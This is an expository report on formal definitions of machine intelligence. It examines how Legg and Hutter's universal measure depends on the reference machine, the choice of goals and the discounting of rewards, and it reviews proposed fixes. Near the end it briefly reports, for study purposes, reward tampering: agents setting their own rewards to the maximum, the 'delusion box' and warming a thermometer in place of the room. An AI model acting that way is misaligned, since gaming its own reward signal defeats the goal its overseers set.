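Alexander developed his voting method partly because Υ depends on the reference machine. He considers only agents and environments that do not randomise. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The margin does not matter, just as chess ratings depend only on who won. Multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 therefore does not change its vote.

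With finitely many voters, this would run into Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem covers voting rules for three or more candidates, which here are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". If a unanimous preference always prevails, and the result between two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two, then one voter is a dictator. A single environment would therefore decide every comparison. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that infinitely many voters can avoid a dictator, and that each rule of this kind corresponds to an ultrafilter.

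An ultrafilter is a collection of sets of voters, which we can think of as the sets that win elections. It has to obey four rules:

- The empty set does not win.
- If a set wins, every larger set that contains it also wins.
- If two sets win, the voters they have in common also win.
- For every set of voters, either that set wins or all the remaining voters do.

An ultrafilter is "free" if no single voter wins alone, which implies that no finite group wins either. The third rule keeps the ranking consistent, though it looks odd for an election. If A beats B in one winning set of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two sets share, and by the third rule those shared environments also form a winning set.

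The method ranks every pair of agents using a numbered list of environments and an ultrafilter, without weights or program lengths. Suppose A beats B in every even-numbered environment and B beats A in every odd-numbered one. By the fourth rule, either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered environments must decide the comparison, but none of the rules determines which. Some free ultrafilters contain the set of even numbers, which makes A more intelligent, while others contain the set of odd numbers, which makes B more intelligent. Even with a fixed ultrafilter, swapping each even-numbered environment with the next odd-numbered one reverses the result.

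If the list contains every computable environment of this kind, then for any two agents A and B that ever behave differently, one free ultrafilter puts A ahead and another puts B ahead. All free ultrafilters agree that A beats B only if A earns more in all but finitely many environments. This never happens. As in the proof about Pareto optimality, one can build an environment that rewards A's choice at the point where the two agents first act differently. Changing what the agent sees afterwards gives infinitely many variants of this environment, and infinitely many others reward B's choice in the same way.

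The winning sets can also be very sparse. If the even numbers win, either the multiples of four win or the other even numbers do. After twenty such halvings, a set containing only one in every 1,048,576 environments outvotes all the others together. In a related result, Alexander proves that if a combined agent acts like A when its first observation is an even number and like B when it is odd, then under every ultrafilter it is exactly as intelligent as A or exactly as intelligent as B. If A is excellent in the even cases and hopeless in the odd ones, and B is the reverse, the combined agent is excellent everywhere but still only ties with one of them.

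Alexander acknowledges that his measure depends on the choice of ultrafilter. He argues that if a definition has to depend on arbitrary choices, it should leave them open as parameters, and that different ultrafilters might measure different types of intelligence. For example, where environments can punish as well as reward, an agent that stops as soon as it has earned a total reward of 1 avoids later losses but gives up later gains. Whether it is more intelligent than an agent that carries on depends on how much risk one accepts, which Alexander also leaves to the choice of ultrafilter.

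This resembles the case for stating whose tasks count, but it has a practical disadvantage. A tester can publish a reference machine or a list of tasks but not a free ultrafilter, because logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that no one can exhibit one.

### Scores that are not real numbers

Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, keep the reference machine but question whether real numbers are fine-grained enough for the scores. In their "Garden of Eden" environment, an agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action. One agent has a 1% chance of taking the forbidden action on each turn, and another has a 99% chance. After ten turns, the first agent has an expected total of about 0.90 and the second has almost 0. Over infinitely many turns, however,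 both agents eventually take the forbidden action with probability 1, so both have an expected total of 0.

They then construct a machine on which the garden alone determines the two agents' scores. Rewards can be negative in their version of the measure, so every environment has a mirror image with the signs of all rewards reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards earns opposite totals in the two, and these cancel out if both environments have the same complexity. On this machine, every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, except that the garden has a complexity of 1 bit and its mirror image has 2 bits. Both agents therefore score (1/2 − 1/4) × 0 = 0, although the first is clearly the better choice for any finite number of turns.

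Their solution is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. In effect, an agent's score becomes the whole sequence of its scores after one turn, two turns, three turns and so on. One sequence is larger than another if the positions where it is larger form a winning set under a chosen free ultrafilter. The first agent is ahead at every position after the start, so it now scores higher under any free ultrafilter.

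The repair is neat but small. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the new score differs from the old one by less than any positive real number, so it can only break ties. The machine still determines all the other rankings. If two agents take the lead on alternate turns and end up with the same limit, their ranking depends on the ultrafilter, which must also be chosen. They acknowledge that discounting would also remove the paradox. With a factor of 0.95, the two agents' values in the garden are about 0.84 and 0.05. They admit that their machine is contrived and conjecture that more familiar machines lead to similar paradoxes, but the sum is too hard to compute for anyone to exhibit one easily.

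### Software and its interpreter

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees AIXI's dependence on its reference machine as a symptom of a wider mistake. Descartes thought mind and body were separate substances that interacted through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers picture software and hardware similarly, with an interpreter in place of the gland, and he calls this "computational dualism". What a program does depends on the interpreter that runs it. In the earlier example, program 0 outputs environment 1 on machine M and environment 3 on machine N. Bennett concludes that any claim about the performance of software by itself is subjective.

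This explanation fits AIXI, whose behaviour changes with the machine that supplies its prior, but it is less convincing for why Υ depends on the machine. Agents A and B earn the same rewards in the three environments whether the tester uses M or N, and only the weights of the environments differ. Describing an agent as a physical part of its environment, as Bennett wants to, does not determine what those weights should be.

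Bennett's alternative starts from the states the world can be in. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. A vocabulary is a finite set of facts, such as those about one computer. A statement is any selection of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements that contain it, including the statement itself.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "red", "green", "soft" and "hard". A learner sees a red, soft fruit that is good to eat and a green, hard one that is not. In Bennett's terms a policy is also a statement, and it is correct if it admits exactly the right answers. The three correct policies are "red", "soft" and "red and soft". Three statements contain "red" ("red", "red and soft", and "red and hard"), so its weakness is 3. The weakness of "soft" is also 3, but the weakness of "red and soft" is 1 because only one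 statement contains both words.

Bennett recommends choosing the weakest correct policy, since an explanation should be no more specific than necessary. He argues that this is more objective than choosing the shortest, because length depends on a policy's form while weakness depends on what it does. He also reports that, in his earlier work, learners needed fewer examples and learned causes better when they chose the weakest policy rather than the simplest.

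### Bennett's upper bound

Bennett uses weakness to define an upper limit on intelligent behaviour. He measures how useful a vocabulary is for a task by subtracting the number of correct outputs from the weakness of the weakest correct policy. In the fruit example, that policy has a weakness of 3 and the only correct output is "red and soft", so the result is 3 − 1 = 2. A learner reaches the limit for a task if it has the vocabulary with the highest result and chooses the weakest correct policy.

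The number is highest when the vocabulary contains every possible fact. No real system can have such a vocabulary, so Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. That conclusion does not follow from the bound alone, because a limit that nothing can reach may still be far above anything humans can do. The bound also applies to one task at a time, so it does not determine which of two agents is more intelligent overall.

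### Does the choice return?

The weakest policy depends on the vocabulary. Suppose we add the word "crimson", which applies only to red fruit, or the word "mushy", which applies only to soft fruit:

| Vocabulary | Weakness of "red" | Weakness of "soft" | Weakness of "red and soft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Four words and "crimson" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Four words and "mushy" | 5 | 6 | 2 |

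After seeing the same two fruits, a learner that follows Bennett's rule will eat red fruit, even if it is hard, when its vocabulary includes "crimson", and soft fruit, even if it is green, when it includes "mushy" instead. An extra word can thus change what the learner concludes from the same evidence, as an extra instruction in a reference machine can.

Bennett also needs a distribution over tasks to claim that weak policies are the most likely to work on new ones. He assumes that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely, because anything else would imply that the environment is biased toward some goals. But equal weighting of this kind made every prediction rule tie in the oatmeal example.

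Read literally, Bennett's definitions lead to the same tie, apart from some marginal cases. For any given inputs, each policy is correct for exactly one set of right answers. Suppose the next two fruits are a hard red one and a soft green one. "Red" is the correct policy if only the first is good to eat, and "soft" is correct if only the second is. If all tasks are equally likely, these two are as well, so a policy's weakness doesn't affect its chance of being correct.

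Bennett relies on earlier proofs for his claim, which holds under a more generous count, in which a policy succeeds whenever it admits all the right answers, even if it also admits wrong ones. With "crimson" in the vocabulary, "red" admits four statements that the first two fruits did not settle, and "soft" admits three. "Red" therefore covers 2^4 = 16 possible sets of further right answers, and "soft" covers 2^3 = 8. If "mushy" replaces "crimson", "soft" covers 16 and "red" covers 8, so equal weights still favour different policies in different vocabularies.

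Bennett's best answer is the complete vocabulary, which contains every fact, so none have to be selected. The weakness of a single fact then depends only on how many states it is true in. If the world distinguishes two shades of red, one shade of green, and one degree each of softness and hardness, there are six states. "Red" is true in four of them and "soft" in three, so "red" is weaker. If the world instead distinguishes two degrees of softness and one shade of each colour, "soft" is weaker.

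Bennett takes the states to be whatever exists, so on his view nobody chooses them. If physics identified the smallest differences between states, that would be a real answer to the objection that the measure is a matter of taste. But he deliberately assumes nothing about what the states are like, so for now anyone calculating weakness has to decide how finely to divide the world.

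## Whether some reference machine is the natural one

Bennett's measure replaces the choice of a reference machine with a choice of vocabulary, so it may be better to keep the machine and look for a good reason to choose a particular one. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called identifying natural universal machines the most important of the open problems he listed, and probably the hardest. As a more modest approach, he suggested listing desirable properties and proving that at least one machine has them all.

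A defender of the measure needs a non-circular reason for calling a reference machine natural. The reason cannot be that the machine ranks agents correctly, since the measure is supposed to supply the ranking. Nor can it be that the machine is simple, unless the defender can define "simple" without using another machine.

### Machines that emulate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to derive weights for the machines from how easily they emulate one another. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. He starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin tosses. A rigged machine prints this string when its program is 0, and when its program starts with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The rigged machine can therefore emulate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine almost certainly needs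 about a million extra bits to emulate the rigged one, because it has to receive the whole string as data.

A random walk among machines can turn this idea into weights. Random bits go into one machine, and if they make it behave like another, the walk moves there. If that takes n bits, the chance of moving is 2^(−n). Each machine's weight would be the share of time the walk spends at it in the long run. Together, these shares are called the stationary distribution.

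Suppose there are only three machines. P and L are ordinary languages and R is rigged. The chances of moving at each turn are:

| | To P | To L | To R |
|---|---|---|---|
| From P | (stays otherwise) | 1/8 | 1/128 |
| From L | 1/8 | (stays otherwise) | 1/128 |
| From R | 1/2 | 1/8 | (stays otherwise) |

In the long run, the walk must enter R as often as it leaves. At each step, it has a 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 chance of leaving if it is at R, and a 1/128 chance of entering R if it is at P or L, so it spends 80 times as many steps at P and L together as at R. R's share of the steps is about 1.2%, and the same reasoning gives 50.3% for P and 48.5% for L, wherever the walk starts. Müller would then use these shares to average over the machines. If R gives some environment a weight of 1/2 and the other two give it almost none, its average weight is only about 0.6%. R loses nearly all its influence without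 anyone having to declare it unnatural, although someone still had to choose these three machines.

### Why the walk never settles

Müller wanted to include every universal machine, which would have removed that choice. He proved that this walk has no stationary distribution.

His proof builds an endless chain of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads two, M₃ reads three. If all the bits are 0, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine, and if they are anything else, it turns into the next machine in the chain. Every machine in the chain is universal, since a row of zeros always leads to an ordinary one. A walk that reaches M₁ stays in the chain forever with probability

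1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

The machines in the chain all differ slightly, so a walk that stays in it never returns to a machine it has left. Every universal machine can emulate M₁, so a walk can enter the chain and stay there wherever it starts. The walk eventually leaves any given machine for good, so each machine's long-run share is zero and the shares cannot add up to 1.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set returns to the same home machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. If that string is seven bits long, the next seven bits return the walk to the home machine with a probability of at least 1/128, so the walk keeps returning there. But someone has to choose the string and the home machine, and the weights depend on those choices.

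### Renaming the outputs

A more general obstacle is that anyone can rename a machine's outputs. Applying any computable rule that exchanges strings one for one, such as swapping 0s and 1s, to everything a machine prints gives another machine. If C emulates D after reading five bits, the renamed C emulates the renamed D after reading the same five bits. Emulation lengths therefore cannot distinguish a set of machines from the renamed set. Müller proves that if a set contains the renamed versions of all its members and has a stationary distribution, each machine has the same weight as its renamed version.

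This would awkwardly give agents A and B from the opening example the same score. Swapping the descriptions of environments 1 and 3 in all of machine M's outputs gives a machine that swaps their weights of 1/2 and 1/8, as N does. If M and its renamed version count equally, environments 1 and 3 both have an average weight of 5/16, and A and B both score 0.4375 on the three environments. Treating all names alike leads back to equal weights and their problem with infinite sets. If the renamings can turn every string into infinitely many others, all of these must have the same probability, which can only be zero. A set that leaves out some renamings avoids this, but then the renamed set is an equally good candidate.

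Müller gives the example of a box of gas. If one person records the particles' positions first and another records their velocities first, the same state of the gas can have two different complexities. He concludes that every attempt to get rid of machine dependence must fail. His theorems support this for criteria that use only emulation lengths. They do not cover a criterion that also depends on what the outputs describe, such as how often the environment they describe occurs in nature, because renaming the outputs changes which strings describe the common environments.

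### Small machines and short compilers

Legg and Hutter instead suggest limiting a machine's size by limiting its number of states and symbols. A Turing machine's rules form a table with an entry for each combination of a state and a symbol on the tape. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With seven states and four symbols, there are 28 entries. Each has 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 possibilities, counting "halt" as an eighth state, so six bits specify an entry and 168 bits specify the whole table. A machine this small can't have a million random bits built in, so the limit excludes Müller's rigged machine.

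A limit on the machine's size is less effective against simple biases, since a rule that punishes every action except doing nothing would add only a few entries to its table. A small table also does not guarantee short programs for the environments people consider simple, because the programs may have to include what the table leaves out. The size of a machine also depends on how we describe it. If we count instructions in a programming language instead of table entries, a different machine may be the smallest, and we would need a reason to prefer one way of counting over the other.

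Leike and Hutter discuss judging a candidate machine by its compilers, the programs that make one machine behave like another. The tester picks a trusted machine U and requires that U can emulate the candidate for few extra bits. The tester can also require the reverse. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their two bad machines:

| Machine | Extra bits for U to emulate it | Extra bits for it to emulate U |
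|---|---|---|
| Indifference machine, for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic machine, for a policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and ε is the expected reward above which AIXI keeps following the dogmatic policy π. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can emulate U using seven extra bits, since 2^(−7) is just below 0.01. For U to emulate the dogmatic machine, the program must also include a description of π. That description is short if π is "do nothing" and about a million bits long if π is a list of a million random moves.

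The indifference machine has the opposite weakness. For a lifetime of a million steps, U needs only a short description of the number one million to emulate the indifference machine, but the indifference machine needs a million-bit key to emulate U. Requiring short compilers in both directions therefore rules out the indifference machine for long lifetimes, and it also rules out dogmas that take many bits to describe.

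Limiting the number of bits needed to emulate U does not rule out machines that make AIXI do nothing. A limit of six bits would exclude the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01, but it would also exclude most ordinary languages, since Kolmogorov expected even reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits. A limit of 300 bits would allow ε to be as small as 2^(−300), and AIXI would then keep doing nothing as long as it expected a reward above about 10^(−90). Leike also considers the machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic unnatural, but if arithmetic is consistent, comparing only outputs would not distinguish it from an ordinary machine.

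Leike and Hutter see a more basic problem: the test "just pushes the choice of the UTM to the reference machine". The test is also symmetric when it requires short compilers in both directions. If a rigged machine is too far from U, then U is equally far from the rigged machine, and someone who trusted the rigged machine would reject U. The test therefore can't show which machine is unnatural.

### Lisp, Prolog or the real world

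Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that there is no canonical universal machine and consider how the choice of machine affects the weight given to different environments. A machine like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly with lists, while one like Prolog, a language built on logical rules, would give more weight to environments with a logical structure.

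For example, one environment might reward an agent for repeating its last few observations in reverse order, and another for working out who is whose grandparent from a list of parents. If each takes 30 bits to describe on the machine that suits it and 40 on the other, reversing has 1,024 times the weight of the family puzzle on the Lisp-like machine, and the ratio is inverted on the Prolog-like one. Legg and Veness point out that developers could raise their agent's score fastest by working on the kind of environment that the machine weights most heavily. The choice of machine can therefore affect which agents people build as well as how they rank them.

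Legg and Veness expect a simple reference machine to emphasise small mathematical and logical problems, like the number sequences in IQ tests. A complex machine could give the most weight to bizarre environments, so they think it should closely resemble the real world, making each challenge as likely in the test as it is in reality. A moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They chose a very simple machine for their own first tests because complex ones are much harder to develop.

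The reference machine that resembles the real world has the best claim to be natural, because evidence can count for or against it. If it made floods more common than rain, observation would show that it was wrong. Choosing this machine brings the measure close to Goertzel's stated weights, except that every computable environment keeps some weight, including kinds of flood that have never happened. But a warehouse robot and a deep-sea probe face quite different problems under the same laws of physics, so someone still has to decide how much each setting counts.

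### Green, grue and program length

Philosophers asked whether simplicity depends on language before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. In 1955 Nelson Goodman introduced "grue", a blend of "green" and "blue". In a version with a fixed date, an emerald is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far was green, so it was also grue. Yet if all emeralds are green, an emerald first examined after 2050 will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

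"Grue" sounds more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date, but which word needs a date depends on the language's basic words. If those are "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2050 and green afterwards), "green" has to be defined as grue before 2050 and bleen afterwards. The length of a program depends in the same way on what is built into the machine. If a machine has "green" built in and needs 20 extra bits for the date, it gives the green hypothesis about a million times the weight of the grue one, while a machine with "grue" built in does the opposite. The two machines differ by one of Müller's renamings, which swaps "green" and "blue" in every report after 2050.

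One answer is that people can see whether a stone is green without looking at a calendar. That gives people a good reason to prefer "green", but it depends on human eyesight, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on particular senses. *Clear Thinking, vague thinking and paradoxes* (2017) objects that nobody can test whether unexamined emeralds are blue, because an emerald is no longer unexamined once someone tests it. The objection works against a version of the puzzle without a date. With a date, anyone can make the test after 2050, and a predictor that expected blue will soon correct itself. The dogmatic prior is harder to correct, because an agent can test its threat only by disobeying.

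Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, extends the point to all predictions that use probabilities. Any set of probabilities corresponds to a code in which likelier outcomes have shorter descriptions, with −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. A forecaster who is 99% sure that the next emerald will be blue is in effect using a code in which "blue" takes about 0.01 bits and "green" about 6.6. Every such forecaster favors outcomes that are simple by some standard, so calling a forecast simple does not justify it without a reason for using that standard.

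Defenders reply that the invariance theorem makes Kolmogorov complexity special. Sterkenburg answers that this depends on whether we fix the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines whose complexities differ by at most 300 bits, the difference per symbol shrinks as sequences get longer, to at most 0.0003 bits after a million symbols. But for a fixed sequence, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. Müller's random string takes about a million bits on one machine and one bit on the other. Scoring agents is closer to this second case, because a few environments with short programs can have most of the weight.

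Sterkenburg also doubts that short programs are essential to Solomonoff's method. The usual universal prior for prediction is the probability that a universal machine produces a sequence when fair coin tosses supply its program. Biased coins provably lead to the same class of priors. If 1 comes up 90% of the time, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, while the shorter program 000 has a probability of only 0.001. So we can also describe a prior that seems to reward short programs as one that rewards programs full of 1s. These predictors are reliable because they cover a broad class, not because they favor simplicity. In *Universal prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg had already concluded that the method does not justify Occam's razor.

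He suspects that arguments for a most natural machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions that help a learner in some worlds and hurt it in others. That seems right, but it need not defeat those arguments, because there may be good evidence for a bias, such as the long record of stones that did not change colour on a particular date. A machine we choose for that reason suits worlds like ours, which is less than Legg and Hutter wanted from a universal measure.

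Another defence is that priors from different machines lead to the same predictions once there is enough data. But no computer can calculate these priors, and the usual answer to that problem is to use computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the defence, because the approximations do not always converge. Convergence could also help only the agents, since the tester's weights in Υ stay fixed.

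### What would count as success

Theorists can often avoid justifying a particular choice of machine. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from algorithmic probability, fixes an arbitrary universal machine. *Realism about the external world* describes a theory that predicts only what holds on every universal machine. The second approach allows almost no comparisons of intelligence, because if two deterministic agents ever act differently in the same situation, a machine can be rigged to rank either one higher.

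A successful proposal would therefore have to narrow down the machines by a property that someone can state without already trusting one of them. The property must hold for at least one universal machine and exclude the dogmatic ones. More than one machine could qualify. If every qualifying machine ranked a planner above a random agent, that ranking would not depend on which one was chosen. Agents C and D, whose scores differ by only about 0.01, might remain unranked, but the measure would still be objective about larger differences.

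The property that singles out one machine would also have to be relevant to intelligence. If someone proved that exactly one universal machine has the smallest possible table of rules, nobody could accuse a tester of picking it to favour an agent. But we would still need a reason to think that agents that do well in environments with short programs on that machine are more intelligent. We have such a reason for a machine that resembles the real world, because a high score predicts success in the situations that agents are likely to meet. However, it is hard to define "the real world" without favouring some agents' surroundings over others'.

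## Whose goals the score counts

Even if everyone agreed on one reference machine, scoring an agent's behaviour would still require choosing a goal, because every behaviour is perfect for some goal. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes or histories by how desirable they are. One such function gives a history a utility of 1 if the agent never acts, and 1 − 2^(−t) if it first acts after t idle steps, so only an agent that never acts gets the maximum. A similar function can be built for any agent that does not randomise, including one that tries to lose at chess, by counting the steps before the first departure from that agent's policy.

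For some utility functions, the best agents are very simple and do nothing that people associate with intelligence, such as modelling the outside world. The forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls this the degeneracy problem and suggests that it may make sense to ask whether an agent is intelligent without specifying its utility function in advance.

### Bits of optimisation

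In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the goal as given and measures what share of possible outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If that share is s, the score is log₂(1/s) bits. The tester needs a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a way to measure how much of the space of outcomes any group of them takes up, which in the simplest case means counting them.

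Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes. The best one scores 10 bits, because only 1 in 1,024 is as good. If we reverse the ordering, the same outcome becomes the worst, all 1,024 are at least as good, and it scores 0. An outcome in the middle scores about 1 bit under either ordering. An outcome picked at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a low positive score doesn't show that the agent was aiming at anything.

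The number of bits also depends on how the tester measures the space of possible outcomes. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what "a million random tries" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if the agent did not act. A thermostat that keeps a room near 20°C scores 10 bits if 1/1,024 of the possible temperatures are that close to 20°C, but 1 bit if the room would be that warm half the time without it.

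One commenter objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits in a single domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". But a single score across domains requires someone to decide how much each domain counts.

### Goals as part of the environment

In Legg and Hutter's measure, rewards from the environment define the agent's goal, so they don't have to name one. If a program simulates a library, their set of environments includes a version that rewards the agent for reaching a door, another that rewards it for shelving books, and one for every other computable reward rule within their limits. Υ averages the agent's performance over all of them. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent without a goal, but argue that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would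 have no practical consequences.

This average rests on two assumptions. One is that simpler reward rules deserve more weight, as Genewein and colleagues make explicit in their account of AIXI's prior. If the rule about the door adds 10 bits to the library program and the rule about the books adds 40, the door rule gets about a billion times as much weight. Occam's razor supports this weighting only when the agent has to find out what earns reward, because a simple guess may then be a sensible start. It doesn't support it for a librarian who already knows her job. The length of a rule measures how hard a goal is to describe, and is weak evidence of how much anyone cares about that goal.

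The other assumption is that the agent wants reward. A robot that shelves books regardless of reward will score badly in the version with the door, even if it could easily have found the door. A low score could therefore mean either that the agent lacks ability or that it has a different goal.

Legg and Hutter recognise that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the environment. The universe contains no rewards for particular agents. Humans make this interpretation internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think it would be more accurate to describe a separate goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent, but they treat it as part of the environment for convenience. Separating it would also make the choice of goal easier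 to see, because someone would have to design the goal system.

### Rewards now and rewards later

A goal also has to specify how much early success counts relative to late success. The first of Legg and Hutter's two agents from the beginning of this report earns 0.9 in every cycle. The second averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 in every cycle, so it falls behind early but has the higher total in the long run.

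Over an endless future, the tester can weight the cycles so that the weights add up to 1. The first agent's value is then always 0.9. With geometric discounting by a factor γ per cycle, the second agent's value is

0.2 + 0.8 × γ^80

The second agent is ahead only if γ is above about 0.9983, which corresponds to planning some 600 cycles ahead. The table gives its value under several weightings:

| Weight of cycle i, before scaling | First agent | Second agent |
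|---|---|---|
| 0.95^i | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.999^i | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1/i² | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 1/(i + 1,000)² | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Legg and Hutter find 1/i² more promising than a geometric factor because it requires no fixed horizon. About half of the weight that remains after cycle k falls in the next k cycles, so an agent looks about as far ahead as it is old. They think people do something similar. If the score starts at birth, however, this weighting heavily favors early rewards, with 61% of the weight on the first cycle and 94% on the first ten. If the tester starts counting 1,000 cycles before the test, as in the last row, the second agent scores higher. The tester therefore has to choose when to start counting instead of choosing γ.

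The rule they finally adopted, that the total reward can never exceed 1, lets each environment set the timing of its rewards. Suppose one environment spreads its rewards evenly over 100 cycles and another over 1,000, and both give no more reward after that. The first agent earns 0.9 in both, while the second earns 0.36 in the short one and 0.936 in the long one. Over these two environments, the second agent scores higher only if the long one has more than 15 times the weight, which means its program must be about four bits shorter. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine now determines how much the measure favors patient agents, even though the formula no longer has a parameter for patience.

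*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, another forum post, objects that a cap on total reward does not reflect reality. A reply points out that without a cap one might have to compare infinities, and both agents here would collect an infinite total. Even with a cap, there may be no best way to behave. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment that gives a reward only once, when the agent first takes a certain action. The reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The total never reaches 1, so this environment stays within the cap.

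### Rewards and punishments

Legg and Hutter's rewards run from 0 to 1, so even a random agent has a positive score. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards run from −1 to 1. Each environment then has a mirror image of the kind Alexander and Pedersen use, with rewards turned into punishments and vice versa. Every agent also has a dual, which reacts to rewards as the original agent would react to equal punishments. In the mirror image, the dual earns the negative of what the original agent earns in the original environment.

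Suppose an environment pays 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at successive steps for the action "up" and nothing for "down". Its mirror image charges the same amounts for "up". A simple learner starts with "up", continues if that brings a reward and switches to "down" for good if it brings a punishment. If both environments have a weight of 1/4, the scores are:

| Agent | Environment | Mirror image | Score |
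|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Random | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Learner | 1 | −1/2 | 0.125 |
| Dual of the learner | 1/2 | −1 | −0.125 |

If the mirror image had a weight of only 1/8, the agent that always goes up would score 0.125 without learning anything. Alexander and Hutter therefore recommend symmetric machines, on which every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. They prove that on such a machine the dual's score is the negative of the original's. An agent that ignores rewards, such as the random agent, is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

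Any universal machine becomes symmetric if every program starts with a bit that sets whether the rewards are reversed, a trick Legg and Veness used. Symmetry rules out one of Leike and Hutter's worst results, in which an agent that does nothing scores close to the top, because such an agent scores 0 on every symmetric machine.

Making the machines symmetric does not remove other biases. On the symmetric versions of machines M and N from the opening example, each program is one bit longer, so environments 1 and 3 keep their relative weights. If agents A and B earn nothing in the mirror images, A still scores higher over the three environments on M, and B still scores higher on N.

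A skilled agent can score 0. Deep Blue gets the same score as the random agent because it chooses its moves from the position on the board and ignores rewards. For every game it wins, an equal punishment in the mirror image of chess, where winning is punished, cancels the reward.

An agent that consistently earns punishments has a negative score, although it may need as much skill as one that earns rewards. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure. It shows how well an agent can push its rewards to either extreme. The learner and its dual then both score 0.125. This measure counts collecting punishments as a goal too, but the robot that shelves books regardless of reward still scores 0.

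### Utility functions in place of rewards

Reward is a special case of utility. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard obtains AIXI from a more general agent by defining the utility of a history as the latest reward in that history. Other utility functions can depend on anything the agent has seen and done.

*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests averaging over utility functions, giving simpler ones more weight, so that a tester need not know the agent's goals. This can make every agent tie, as in the bit-guessing example. If each utility function u with values between 0 and 1 has the same weight as its opposite, 1 − u, every agent averages 1/2. If the weights are unequal, an agent can score well because the outcomes it happens to produce have high utility under the weighting set by the reference machine.

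Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the tie because the agent can learn its goal from the rewards, and Goertzel's avoids it because the agent receives the goal as an input. An average over all goals can therefore measure ability only if the agents can find out which goal to pursue.

Other proposals leave the utility function open. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) offer a measure for agents that are part of their environment. The environment computes the agents, can modify them, and limits their time and space. As *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* summarises it, the tester chooses a utility function and a random process that describes how the universe develops. An agent's intelligence is the expected utility when the universe starts with that agent's program in it. This is more realistic than Υ, in which nothing in the environment can damage the agent,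 but the score depends on both of the tester's choices. The post argues that the framework is too general without limits on the process, and acknowledges that its own alternative does not solve the degeneracy problem either.

If goals change, the tester must also decide which version counts, because agents that treat the change differently can each do best by their own standard. *Universal agents and utility functions* uses a hypothetical screen that displays the current utility function to distinguish three kinds of agent. Suppose the screen shows "apples" today and "pears" from tomorrow on. Today each agent can pick one fruit and plant one tree, which will bear fruit later. The first agent acts as if today's goal would last, so it picks an apple and plants an apple tree. The second anticipates the change and wants to do well by whatever the screen shows at each moment, so it picks an apple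 but plants a pear tree. The third cares only about what the screen will show at the end, so it picks a pear and plants a pear tree.

A utility function based on what an agent observes can also reward it for deceiving itself. If the goal is a thermometer reading of 20°C, warming the thermometer earns as much utility as warming the room. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this by giving agents a "delusion box" that lets them change their own inputs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. Because the agent has to learn the model, the designer can choose the goal only by describing in advance what the agent should look for in it, such as a warm room.

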